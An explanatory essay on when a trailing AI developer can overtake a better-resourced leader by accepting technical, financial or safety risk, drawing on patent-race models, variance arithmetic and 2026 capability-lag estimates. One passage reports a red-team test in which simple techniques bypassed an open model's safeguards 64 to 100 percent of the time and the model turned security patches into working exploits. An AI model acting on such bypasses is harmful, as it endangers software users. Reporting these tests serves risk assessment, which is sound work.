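# When a trailing AI developer can overtake the leader by accepting more risk

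## Races, resource gaps and the kinds of risk a developer can take

In a technology race, several organisations work toward the same invention, and most of the reward goes to whoever finishes first. Economists have modelled such races since the late 1970s, often with patents in mind. Companies that develop large AI models compete in a similar way and need roughly the same resources: computing power or "compute" (chips, data centres and the electricity to run them), data, skilled staff and money. Some have many times more of these than others. A poorer developer can stay behind or take a risk that its richer rivals decline. The question is how large a shortfall such risks can make up, especially when the developers are racing toward AI that improves itself.

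Suppose two developers reach the same milestone, an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering, but one gets there three months after the other and with half the compute. Gan (2026) models their progress from there in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the model, research speed depends on how capable the developer's current AI is and how much compute goes into research. Extra compute has diminishing returns, with one percent more making research half a percent faster (a research elasticity of 0.5). Compute doubles every six months. The developer with more compute then needs 18 months, called the takeoff period, to get from the first milestone to AI that surpasses top human experts in every field of science.

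In the equations, a developer with half the research compute and the same starting date needs 22.1 months. (Gan halves the share of compute that goes to research, but halving the total has the same effect in the equations.) With the late start as well, the poorer developer finishes about 23 months after the richer one started, so five months behind. The combined delay is smaller than one might expect because compute keeps growing, so a developer that works later has more of it. Gan took the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and does not offer these numbers as estimates of any real company.

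In Gan's baseline, a poorer developer that is five months behind cannot win just by reallocating its own resources. Half of all compute goes to research, 5 percent to safety work and 45 percent to serving customers. Even if the poorer developer turned away every customer, stopped all safety work and put every chip into research, it would only just match its rival's research compute and would still finish about a month late. To win, it would need a better idea, outside funding or a rival that slows down.

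The *leader* here is the developer with more resources, which is expected to finish first if nobody changes course. The other developer is a *laggard*. The leader's *margin* is how far ahead it is, in months unless stated otherwise, and the laggard's *resource deficit* is its shortfall in compute, money, data or staff. *Leapfrogging* means moving from behind to ahead, so narrowing the gap without passing the leader does not count.

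Overtaking a rival with similar resources seems much easier than overtaking one with far more. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States. Chinese models came within four months of the frontier at their closest. The richest American developers, however, often change places with one another. In Epoch AI's scores, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro edged past OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex in February 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro edged past Gemini two weeks later. Each step was about one point, well inside the error range, so any single change is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

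In the sense that matters for a race, self-improving AI is AI that speeds up AI research. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, who describes self-improvement as a matter of degree. At one end are mundane uses that companies have relied on for years, such as having AI write code to filter training data. At the other end, a model builds its successor, which builds the next, with no human intervention or understanding. In Gan's model, the same compute yields research ten times as fast at the end of the takeoff period as at the start. Progress therefore reaches its halfway point at about month 15, and the second half takes only the last three months. A developer with better AI, or more chips to run it on, also gets more help with its next model, so a lead can grow even if the gap in compute stays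 the same.

### Compute, months and capability

The gap between two developers can be measured in compute, time or capability, with no fixed conversion between them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Yet according to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download), many of them Chinese, trailed the best closed ones by an average of only four months in early 2026, which corresponded to eight points on its capability index.

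Converting a compute gap into a gap in months requires the research elasticity and an estimate of how much the laggard can copy. According to a guess in Epoch AI's newsletter, distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs) could shrink a tenfold compute disadvantage several-fold without removing it. Such copying helps a laggard get close to the leader, but of the routes the newsletter considers, only finding new methods faster than the leader gives a developer with fewer resources a chance of taking the lead.

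Converting a lag in months into a capability gap requires knowing how fast capability is growing. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones, and calculates that closed models can therefore handle tasks 1.74 times as long, measured by how much time the tasks take a person. The calculation uses the rate at which the task length closed models can handle is growing, which is a doubling every 5.5 months. If it doubled every two months, the same lag would mean tasks more than four times as long. A gap in index points doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of time either. Eight points correspond to a four-month lag on average, but OpenAI took eight and a half months to gain about that many between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

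A three-month lead could mean a trivial difference in ability at the start of a takeoff and an enormous one at the end. Gan's equations imply that the first three months cover about 4 percent of the way from the first milestone to the last, and the final three months cover half of it.

### What a laggard can stake

*Technical risk* is the chance that a research approach fails. Developers accept it for a chance at a breakthrough, such as a training method that needs far less compute. Epoch AI's newsletter suggests why a trailing developer might accept more of it. A shortage of compute pushes developers toward risky "moonshots", while a developer whose training runs are many times larger also loses many times more when an untried idea fails. Failure mainly hurts the developer that took the risk, which wastes chips and loses months. People can easily overrate such bets if they look only at the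 developers now doing well. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) concedes that a comparison based on the two fastest-improving Chinese developers picks out those "whose risky bets have worked out".

*Financial risk* means staking revenue, borrowed money or the company's survival on the race, which gives the developer more resources now. Gan's division of compute already includes a mild form, since moving chips from customers to research reduces current sales. Borrowing heavily to buy chips is a stronger form. If the race goes badly, owners and lenders lose their money and employees may lose their jobs. Unlike the other kinds of risk, financial risk can directly narrow the resource gap, but a leader with higher revenue can usually borrow too, probably on better terms.

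*Safety risk* is the added chance of a harmful accident or a loss of control that comes from skipping precautions. Skipping them saves time, though it is hard to say how much; scaling01 guesses that more thorough testing by American developers could add about a month to their real lead over Chinese ones. Everyone bears the risk. In Gan's model, a catastrophe at any one developer wipes out what all of them stood to gain, yet each developer counts only its own share of the danger that its speed creates, which is a third when there are three equal developers. The model excludes losses to people outside the companies, so even the developers' joint interest leaves out most of those who would suffer.

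A release from September 2026 shows how these harms can fall on outsiders. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.3, a Zhipu AI model that can build complete cyberattacks on its own. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. The testers work for Anthropic, a competitor, and they acknowledge that defenders can use the same abilities. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists a separate test in which GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update. Firefox users would bear the damage from such attacks if safeguards were weak. These tests don't establish that Zhipu AI skipped safeguards in order to catch up.

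A single decision can carry more than one kind of risk. A radical new training method may fail, which is a technical risk that harms only the developer. If it works, it may endanger everyone by producing a much stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, which Gan counts as a source of catastrophic danger.

### How far apart developers stood in late 2026

The broadest statement about current margins comes from *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay in favour of pacing, which means deliberately advancing capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (passage reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The passage gives no method, and it is also meant to show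 that a training delay at Anthropic was a real sacrifice, which gave Amodei a reason to describe margins as thin. But Amodei knows what at least one company has not released, and the range is fairly consistent with Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since 2023, with extremes of 4 and 14.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, answers a narrower question more exactly. For each open-weight model, Raschka counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index that keeps a common scale over time. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These lags grow by a day every day until a better open-weight model is released. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November.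 Several earlier flagships launched between 71 and 130 days behind, so a lag of two to four months at launch is not new.

The gap looks larger in cybersecurity. Lee and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026) put GLM-5.3 6 to 7 months behind the closed frontier. A few months earlier, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested GLM-5.3's predecessor and another open model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. The lag was shorter on narrow tasks and longer on simulated attacks that require many steps, though AISI considers the evidence from the simulated attacks weaker because it rests on fewer tests. The two groups used different tests, so their figures don't show whether the gap widened again over the summer.

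Estimates of the lag are less precise than their decimal places suggest, because they depend on the choice of test. For Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, scaling01 calculated a lag of about one and a half months on one popular index and about five months on Epoch AI's, while Raschka's method gives 95 days. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Developers can tune their models to tests they have seen, which may explain part of that difference.

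All these lags are also backward-looking, in that they measure how long ago the leader was where the laggard is now. For a laggard deciding whether to take more risk, it would be more useful to know how long it will take to reach the leader's current level. In July 2026 scaling01 tried to estimate this by extending the trend for Chinese models, and projected that they would match Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April, about 11 months after its announcement. The backward-looking trend gave about six months.

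Open-weight models are an imperfect proxy for trailing developers, because some of the strongest challengers to any leader are other closed developers. Amodei's "few months" is the only figure here for those developers. The scores also don't measure how many copies of a model a developer can run at once, which would matter a great deal if those copies were doing the research.

The largest omission is unreleased models. Raschka notes that developers may have reached a given score earlier in private. According to scaling01, Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. Claude Fable 5, which has almost the same score on Epoch AI's index, became public on 9 June. Raschka counts Ergo's 177-day lag from that June release, and counting from February instead would make it about 282 days. This correction is rough because the February version may have differed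 from the one Anthropic later announced.

Developers may be keeping more of their capabilities hidden. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports, citing more than two dozen sources, that both companies have models that many employees do not believe can be released safely. Laggards presumably keep some models back too, so public comparisons could err in either direction. But if the leaders are the ones withholding their best work, these comparisons understate their lead.

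## When a follower can overtake: patent-race models

In a patent race, the first firm to make an invention gets the patent, and a firm that comes second, even by a day, gets much less. Models of these races can show when the trailing firm, which economists usually call the follower, keeps going and when it can get ahead.

Loury, Lee and Wilde, Reinganum and others, writing between 1979 and 1982, assumed that a firm's chance of making the discovery today depends only on its research today. This works like a lottery, where someone who has bought tickets for ten years has no better chance in the next draw than a newcomer who buys the same number. No firm can pull ahead, so they all keep competing until one succeeds. In other models from those years, which left out chance, the firm with the slightest advantage was certain to win, so its rivals did not compete.

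*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) studies cases between these extremes, using three models of a race between two equally efficient firms. Leapfrogging here means taking over as the favourite, which differs from winning because a firm that is behind throughout may still get lucky and make the discovery first.

### A head start that nobody can pass

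In their simplest model, a firm's rate of discovery, μ(ω), depends only on its experience ω, the total time it has spent on the research. The rate rises with experience. If the patent is worth V and research costs c per unit of time, the firm's expected profit at any moment is μ(ω)V − c, which is negative at first and becomes positive once the firm has learned enough. Neither firm can speed up, so the one that starts first always has more experience as long as it keeps going. The race would be profitable for one firm alone, but both would lose money if neither dropped out.

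In an invented example, research costs each firm $10 million a year, the patent is worth $15 million, and interest is zero. The yearly discovery rate equals the firm's years of experience, so a firm with six months of experience has about a 4 percent chance of success in the next month. A firm working alone would take 15 months and make about $2.5 million on average. If two firms started together and both kept going, each would lose about $1.4 million on average. If one firm had a one-month head start and both kept going, the laggard would still win 46 percent of the time.

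It gives up anyway, and Fudenberg and colleagues show why by working backward. As the firms gain experience, each approaches a point where it would rather stay than quit even if its rival never quits. The leader reaches that point 19 days after the laggard starts, while the laggard needs about two months. On day 19 the leader is therefore certain to stay, and the laggard quits because it would lose money by staying too. Just before day 19, the leader knows it will soon have the race to itself, so it stays then as well. The same reasoning applies at each earlier moment, back to the start. The laggard can foresee this, and since research in those early days costs more than it brings in on average, it quits at once.

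This is an extreme case of *preemption*, in which a lead makes rivals give up. Any head start, however small, makes the follower quit, even though it would have had a good chance of winning if it had stayed in the race.

Even when firms can vary their effort, a laggard needs more than extra effort to leapfrog the leader, because a leader that sees the laggard speed up can speed up too. This is even easier if the leader has more money and compute.

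### Why laggards stay in the race

AI developers don't quit as soon as they fall behind. Chinese developers, for example, have trailed the frontier since 2023 and kept going. The patent-race model probably fails here because it assumes that only the winner gets paid. In the example above, a prize of $2.8 million for the runner-up, less than a fifth of the patent's value, would be enough to keep the laggard in the race. Trailing AI developers can earn a prize of this kind by selling a model that is a few months behind the best one.

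The runner-up prize keeps the laggard in the example racing, but the laggard stays a month behind throughout and can win only by luck. A large second prize may even reduce the effort to come first. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, varied how much the losing firm could earn by imitating the winner. As that amount rose toward the winner's prize, both firms did less research, and the race became a waiting game in which each would gain from the other's work.

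A laggard's funding depends on what its investors expect second place to be worth. If they come to believe that the first developer through a takeoff will capture nearly everything, they lose the commercial reason to fund one that is unlikely to win. A government that wants a domestic supplier might still fund it. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985), the winner depends on each side's position, how much it values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it makes progress. A backer that cares enough about winning could therefore make an apparent laggard the favourite.

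### A lucky first stage

Fudenberg and colleagues next split the race into two stages. A firm must make a preliminary invention, such as working out the basic concept, before it can start on the patentable product. The firm with more experience is more likely to make the preliminary invention first, but its rival may get lucky and beat it. If so, the rival leapfrogs the old leader and becomes the favourite to win, because it can start on the product while the old leader is still working on the first stage.

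Whether the overtaken firm then quits depends on what it can still expect to earn. In the simplest version, firms in the second stage make the final discovery at a constant rate θ. A firm alone in that stage expects to earn (θV − c)/(r + θ), where c is now the cost of second-stage research and r is the interest rate. If both firms reach it, each expects (θV − c)/(r + 2θ), which is about half as much when interest is low. The overtaken firm can gain only this smaller amount, and it still has to pay for the rest of the first stage. It quits if it has little experience, but past a certain level of experience it stays, because it is likely to make the preliminary invention soon as well.

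A follower that makes the preliminary invention early may drive the old leader out of the race, rather than gain only the temporary lead that a late invention would bring. Depending on the costs and discovery rates, a follower may quit at the start, quit after trying for a limited time, or stay in unless the leader completes the first stage early.

In AI, a laggard has a better chance of winning if progress comes in a few large steps, because over many small ones luck averages out and the developer with more resources usually finishes first. Suppose a laggard has half the leader's research compute, the elasticity of research speed with respect to compute is 0.5, and each developer completes steps at a rate proportional to its research speed. The laggard then works at 71 percent of the leader's speed. If the two start level and neither quits, the laggard has a 41 percent chance of finishing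 first when the race takes one breakthrough and a 22 percent chance when it takes ten of equal difficulty. With a tenth of the leader's compute, its chances are 24 percent with one breakthrough and less than 1 percent with ten.

Judging by public test scores, AI development looks more like the race with many steps, since the leading American developers have passed one another by about a point at a time. A training method that needed far less compute would be a larger step. A trailing developer can bet on finding one, but that bet raises the variance of its results.

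The milestone that opens a takeoff, AI that can automate machine-learning engineering, resembles a preliminary invention in that it speeds up everything afterward. But a richer developer overtaken at this point has good reasons to stay in the race. In Gan's equations, a developer with half the compute would have to reach the milestone almost ten months before its rival to finish the takeoff at the same time. The rival has twice as much compute at every date, and because compute keeps growing, its late start again matters less. A breakthrough that puts a poorer developer three or four months ahead would therefore not be enough to finish first, unless it also attracted money for more chips or kept making research more efficient.

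The two-stage model also assumes that everyone learns of the preliminary invention immediately. This news can encourage a rival as well as deter it. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) discusses a model by Choi in which nobody knows at first how hard the first stage is, so one firm's success encourages the other by showing that the problem is probably easier than it might have been.

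A firm that discovers a faster technology may prefer to hide it. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) models firms that can either develop a product with an old technology or search for a faster one. If a firm learns that its rival has found the faster technology, it may abandon its own search and hurry to finish with the old one. Hiding the discovery prevents this reaction. Firms in the model hide their discoveries when the prize for winning is very large and the law strongly protects anyone who was already using an invention before a rival patented it. AI developers rely less on patents than these firms do, but the large prize and the wish to keep rivals from reacting seem to carry over. A leader that doesn't know it has been overtaken might then continue at its usual pace.

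### Effort the leader cannot see

In the remaining model by Fudenberg and colleagues, research progress involves no luck. The first firm to complete a fixed number of steps gets the patent. In each period a firm can rest, take one step or sprint two steps, and sprinting costs more than twice as much as taking one step. Each firm sees its rival's move only after the period ends.

When the laggard is one step behind, both sides have to be unpredictable. The leader sometimes takes one step and sometimes sprints, while the laggard sometimes quits and sometimes sprints. If the leader always took one step, the laggard could sprint and draw level before the leader noticed. If the leader always sprinted, the laggard would quit, and the leader would then be sprinting unnecessarily. Very early in a long race, though, a laggard may quit even when it is only one step behind. A laggard two or more steps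 behind can't draw level within a single period, so it drops out.

Even a laggard only one step behind can have little chance of winning. Suppose the patent is worth 100, a sprint costs 12, a single step costs 5, and the leader is one step from the end. The equations imply that the leader sprints 76 percent of the time and the laggard quits 86 percent of the time. The laggard draws level about 3 percent of the time and, because a coin toss settles ties, wins the patent less than 2 percent of the time. On average, its wins only just cover the cost of its sprints. Fudenberg and colleagues do not hold firmly to that last result, and they expect a laggard to do better when discovery is uncertain and firms take a long time to see a rival's effort.

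A laggard can gain at most the length of the delay multiplied by its speed advantage before the leader sees it. If the delay is halved, a laggard competes only when it is no more than half a step behind. As the delay shrinks toward zero, any lead is again enough to make the laggard quit.

AI developers have a delay of this kind because they use models internally before releasing them. For Mythos Preview, it was about three and a half months. Consider a rival as large as the leader, and suppose both begin with half their compute in research, as in Gan's baseline. If the rival secretly moved all its compute into research, it would work 41 percent faster. Even without the extra help from its improving AI, it would gain about six weeks over those three and a half months, which could be enough to overtake a leader that is only slightly ahead.

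But it would also have to turn away every customer, which could hardly stay secret. A laggard with half the leader's compute would have to do the same just to keep pace. A better training method is much easier to hide than a sudden shortage of chips for customers, so secrecy probably helps most when a laggard already has a better method. Leaders keep secrets too, so a laggard may sprint to close a gap that is much larger than it thinks. Secrecy also makes agreements to slow down harder to sustain, because a developer can build a lasting lead before its rival responds, as *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows.

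### Who works harder

In the main model of *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), the leader makes more effort than the laggard, and efforts rise as the gap narrows. The laggard therefore doesn't outwork the leader, which might have let it make up ground without luck or secrecy. *From tug-of-war to Brownian Boost* (Hammond, 2025) describes the version of the race that Harris and Vickers called a tug-of-war. The firms compete in rounds, and spending more improves a firm's odds of winning a round. Each win moves the firm a step closer to the patent and its rival a step further away.

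Later work on tug-of-war races suggests that firms spend heavily around a pivotal point and much less once one of them is well past it. The firm closer to the patent then needs to spend only a little, but still spends more than its rival. A firm is also discouraged if its rival has more to gain from the patent. It expects to be outspent and makes little effort, so the rival wins without spending much.

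Laboratory evidence for this is mixed. *Racing with uncertainty* (2001) reports an experiment based on the model, in which leaders did not invest more than laggards who were only moderately behind, and the race did not become more like a monopoly as the gap widened. The experiment in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* fits the theory better. Average effort was highest among tied players, lower among leaders and lowest among laggards, and players who started behind won less often. A laggard can also change how much risk it takes, and in the model in *Hail Mary Pass* (2023) it gambles before it drops out.

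Doraszelski found conditions under which the laggard works harder than the leader. In his model, a firm's discovery rate is λu + γz^ψ, where u is its current research effort and z is the knowledge it has built up, some of which it gradually forgets. The constants λ and γ set how much each contributes. Knowledge keeps contributing even if the firm stops doing research, so a firm with a lot of it can reduce its effort. If ψ is 1, each unit of knowledge adds the same amount to the discovery rate, and the laggard worked harder in all of the hundreds of usable combinations of settings that Doraszelski tried.

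With ψ at 2, each new unit of knowledge adds more than the last. In this case, the laggard often worked less hard than the leader until it had built up enough knowledge. It worked harder than the leader throughout in only 13 percent of combinations.

Even a laggard that works harder usually loses. In one simulation with ψ at 1, the leader began with one and a half times the knowledge that both firms would eventually settle at, and the laggard began with none. The laggard worked harder the whole time and the gap shrank, but it won only about 28 percent of races. It never became the favourite, because two identical firms behave identically once their knowledge is equal, so a laggard in this model can draw level with the leader but can't pass it. The leader relaxes because doing so only slightly reduces its chance of winning.

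The leader has less reason to relax when AI speeds up AI research. Doraszelski's formula adds knowledge and current effort, but in a takeoff they multiply, because a better AI gets more research out of every chip. Doraszelski notes that a multiplicative formula would give the leader more reason to keep investing and shift the race toward the pattern in which the leader pulls away. Harris and Vickers's model, in which the leader works hard, therefore seems to fit self-improving AI better, at least for developers that share little with each other.

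A laggard benefits when the leader's knowledge spreads, whether or not the leader shares it willingly. In *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (2026), a leader's extra research makes the laggard's research less effective if the leader can keep exclusive control of what it learns, but more effective if the knowledge spreads through imitation, reverse engineering or staff changing jobs. In the AI scenario of *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), however, the laggard learns from the leader's frontier only while it is behind, so this help stops if it overtakes.

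## Betting on riskier research: what higher variance can and cannot win

A trailing developer that can't outwork the leader can still choose research whose results vary more. It might give up steady improvements for a programme that usually achieves little but occasionally achieves a great deal. This raises the *variance* of its results, which measures how widely they spread around their average. The standard deviation measures the same spread in the same units as the results.

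Suppose each developer's result follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the two results are independent, and the laggard is 2 behind on average. The difference between the results has a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41, so the laggard finishes ahead about 8 percent of the time. If the laggard raises its standard deviation to 2, its chance rises to 19 percent. Its chance is 26 percent at a standard deviation of 3 and 42 percent at 10.

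More variance can't raise the laggard's chance of winning to 50 percent. The laggard is 2 behind on average, and because both bell curves are symmetric, it ends up more than 2 behind exactly half the time. It also loses when it ends up between 0 and 2 behind. More variance makes these narrower losses rarer but can't eliminate them, and the same is true of any symmetric gamble that leaves the laggard's average unchanged.

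Risky research may also be worse on average, which lowers these chances:

| Laggard's standard deviation | Chance of winning, average unchanged | Average lower by 1 | Average lower by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 19% | 9% | 4% |
| 3 | 26% | 17% | 10% |
| 10 | 42% | 38% | 35% |

A trailing developer that can raise the standard deviation of its results from 1 to 3 improves its chance of overtaking the leader as long as its average result falls by less than about 2.5. A drop of that size would more than double its deficit. The further behind the developer starts, the larger the drop it can accept.

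Gan's takeoff model converts these figures into months. A laggard that starts on the same date as the leader with half the research compute finishes about 4 months after the leader. For a one-in-four chance of finishing first, the difference between the two finishing dates would need a standard deviation of about 6 months. A laggard with a tenth of the compute finishes about 15 months after the leader, and the same chance would need a standard deviation of about 22 months, which is longer than the leader's whole takeoff.

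### Gambles that usually pay off

A symmetric gamble is inefficient for a trailing developer because its best outcomes put the developer further ahead than it needs to be. The developer would do better with a lopsided gamble in which it usually ends up just ahead of the leader and otherwise loses everything.

Suppose the leader is certain to score 100, while the laggard expects 60 on average and can't score below zero. If the laggard has probability p of scoring 100 or more, those outcomes contribute at least 100p to its average, so p can't exceed 60 percent (Markov's inequality). If a tie counts as a win, the laggard can reach this limit with a gamble that has a 60 percent chance of scoring 100 and otherwise scores zero. A gamble that lowers the laggard's average to 45 also lowers the limit to 45 percent.

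If scores measure research output and the research elasticity is 0.5, a laggard with half the leader's compute can expect to score about 71 to the leader's 100, and one with a tenth can expect about 32. Their chances of winning are therefore at most about 71 and 32 percent. Actual chances will usually be lower, because reaching these limits takes a gamble that either barely beats the leader or produces nothing, and research rarely offers one. A typical long shot has a small chance of a very large success. If that chance is one in ten, the laggard wins one time in ten, however far past the leader the success would take it.

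The limit also depends on how much the laggard can lose. If its score could fall to minus 100, it could keep an average of 60 and have an 80 percent chance of reaching 100. Borrowing can have this effect, since it lets the developer lose more than it owns.

A leader can make its own result less predictable, and so harder for the trailing developer to target. Hart (2016), in *Allocation Games with Caps*, mentions research races as one use of Lotto games. In these games, each player chooses how to spread its possible results around a fixed average, and the higher result wins. Brethouwer, van Ginkel and Lindelauf (2024), in *General Lotto Games with Scouts*, give the solution, which Hart proved in 2008. A weaker side with average B beats a stronger side with average R with probability B/(2R). With averages of 60 and 100, that is 30 percent, half the Markov limit.

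The leader achieves this by making every result between 0 and 200 equally likely. A laggard that scores 100 then wins half the time, and one that scores 50 wins a quarter of the time. Each extra point adds half a percentage point to the laggard's chance, so a laggard that averages 60 wins at most 30 percent of the time, however it spreads its scores. Its best reply is to score zero 40 percent of the time and otherwise copy the leader's spread. In the compute examples, the laggard's chance would be 35 percent with half the leader's compute and 16 percent with a tenth.

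Information about the leader can make up for some of this. Brethouwer and colleagues studied a military version of the game, in which the weaker side sometimes sees how many troops the stronger side has sent before deciding whether to match them or send none. With 60 troops against 100, seeing them 30 percent of the time raises the weaker side's chance of winning from 30 to 45 percent. If it sees them at least 60 percent of the time, the stronger side gains nothing from being unpredictable, and the weaker side wins 60 percent of the time. Information is probably worth less to AI developers, because they can see their rivals' released models but usually not the unreleased ones, and they can't produce a chosen research result on demand.

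Hart also studied games with a cap on how high a player can score. Some research approaches have a similar cap. If a laggard's approach can never score more than 90 and the leader is certain to score 100, extra variance cannot help the laggard win.

### Bad bets worth taking

In the patent races of the previous section, a laggard often quits as soon as it falls behind, but the chance to gamble can keep it in the race. In *Hail Mary Pass*, each developer chooses between steady progress and a risky method whose progress is partly random. Only the developer currently ahead can make the final discovery. The laggard always uses the risky method while it stays in the race, even if that method is slower on average.

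The equations can be used to estimate when a laggard is too far behind to keep gambling. Suppose the leader needs two years on average to make the discovery, the yearly chance of discovery multiplied by the prize is three times the yearly cost of research, and the interest rate is 5 percent. Suppose also that the risky method is as fast as the safe one on average, but its progress over a year has a standard deviation of six months' worth. The laggard then keeps gambling until it is almost seven months behind. A laggard three months behind wins 24 percent of the time.

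If the risky method were a quarter slower on average, the laggard would quit once it was about six months behind, and its chance of winning from three months behind would fall to 17 percent. Doubling the spread at the original average speed would keep it in the race until it was more than 13 months behind. A laggard in this model can therefore tolerate a method that is fairly slow on average, but it needs a lot of variance and would quit at once if there were none.

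Some contestants lose a good deal on such bets. *Gambling in Contests* (Seel and Strack, 2012) models contests like casino tournaments, where everyone starts with a stake, gambles in private and stops if bankrupt. The player with the most at the end wins the prize. Players gamble even when the odds are against them, and they lose most on average when the odds are only slightly unfavourable, because they stop sooner when the odds are terrible. With two equal players, the formulas imply that the average loss peaks at about 9 percent of the starting stake. A player who starts with less than the other takes more risk to make up for it.

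A trailing developer might similarly choose research that it would reject if it cared only about average progress. Its investors would bear much of the cost, but they might accept it if they also cared mainly about finishing first.

### When the leader plays safe

In the bell-curve example, a leader that eliminates all variance in its own results cuts an ordinary laggard's chance of winning from 8 percent to 2 percent. If the laggard has raised its standard deviation to 3, eliminating the leader's variance only lowers that chance from 26 percent to 25 percent. The leader still does better this way than by raising its own standard deviation to 3, which would give the laggard a 32 percent chance.

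*R&D Competition when Firms Choose Variance* (Cabral, 2003) models a race with no fixed end and finds sufficient conditions for the leader to choose a safe technology and the laggard a risky one. *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices*, a 1987 model of a two-stage race, also found that the laggard is more likely to pick the riskier path. The reason is easiest to see when there is a limit to how much a bigger lead can earn. A leader near that limit gains little from pulling further ahead and loses a lot if the laggard catches up, while the laggard has much to gain and little left to lose.

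Developers that are close together may both gamble. *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?* (Anderson and Cabral, 2007) models a race in which the players' choices change the variance of the gap between them but not its average movement. Payoffs rise with a player's lead, up to a limit. According to the working paper by Cabral and Anderson (2004), patient players take risks when far enough behind and play safe when far enough ahead. Under a further condition, both take risks while neither is far ahead, so one of them soon becomes dominant. *Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps* finds that when contests have performance targets and handicaps, a contestant in a middle position may do best with an intermediate amount of risk.

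The leading American AI developers are usually a few months apart, a gap at which they may all take risky bets. If so, a laggard can't count on its richer rivals to avoid technical risk. A developer far behind them has a stronger reason to gamble than they do, but it also needs a much larger success.

A leader may also gamble if the risky method is better on average. In the example from *Hail Mary Pass*, the leader always uses the risky method if it is at least 15 percent faster on average. If the advantage is smaller, the leader uses it only when the laggard is close to quitting. A success would then drive the laggard out, while a failure would still leave the leader well ahead. Anderson and Cabral's model can't produce this behaviour because its players never quit.

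Both kinds of model may understate how much a leader would risk during a takeoff. If a longer lead keeps making a developer's research faster, the rewards of a lead don't level off until it is very large. Until then, the leader might have as much to gain from a gamble as to lose.

### Several laggards at once

A leader that is fairly safe from each rival can still have a large chance of being overtaken by at least one of them. If five laggards each have an independent 10 percent chance of passing it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent.

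The chance that at least one laggard succeeds depends heavily on whether their bets are independent. If all five bet on the same idea and it works either for everyone or for nobody, that chance stays at 10 percent. The leader's luck also links their chances, because a bad result for the leader helps all five. In the bell-curve example, five laggards that are each 2 behind with a standard deviation of 1 have an 8 percent chance apiece of beating the leader. Treating those chances as independent would give a 34 percent chance that at least one beats the leader, but the true figure is 24 percent.

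If all five raise their standard deviations to 3, that chance rises to 74 percent. The leader is still the most likely single winner, but it wins only 26 percent of the time. It can increase its chance to 34 percent by raising its own standard deviation to 3 as well. Taking more risk helps the leader here, although it did not against a single risk-taking laggard, because an ordinary good result is unlikely to beat the luckiest of five.

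*Modifying Variability and Correlations in Winner-Take-All Contests* (Gaba, Tsetlin and Winkler, 2004) reaches a related result for contests in which a fixed share of contestants win. If fewer than half can win, a contestant improves its chance by taking more risk and by making its results less similar to everyone else's. This remains the best choice when all the others can do the same. If more than half can win, caution and imitation are better.

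Whether a trailing developer should take long shots therefore depends on what it counts as winning. It should avoid them if it only wants to remain one of four profitable companies out of six, but take them if it believes that only the first company through a takeoff will be worth much.

### Taking a different path from the leader

A trailing developer can also gamble by taking an approach the leader isn't taking, even if that approach is no riskier in itself. When both take the same approach, they tend to succeed or fail together, which leaves the gap unchanged.

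*Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) models this choice. In every period, two developers with equal, fixed budgets each choose between two research paths. A success moves a developer up one step. Developers on the same path succeed or fail together, while results on different paths are independent. In Cabral's example, two laboratories are looking for a better superconductor. If success depends only on which ceramic they test, they get the same result when they choose the same one.

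Once the leader is far enough ahead, it wants to be on the same research path as the laggard, while the laggard wants to be on a different one. If there are two equally promising paths, each side can keep its choice unpredictable only by picking at random with equal odds. If one path is slightly better, the leader chooses it more than half the time and the laggard less than half. The better path also appeals to the laggard, but the leader is now more likely to choose it, so the laggard would be less likely to change the gap by choosing it too.

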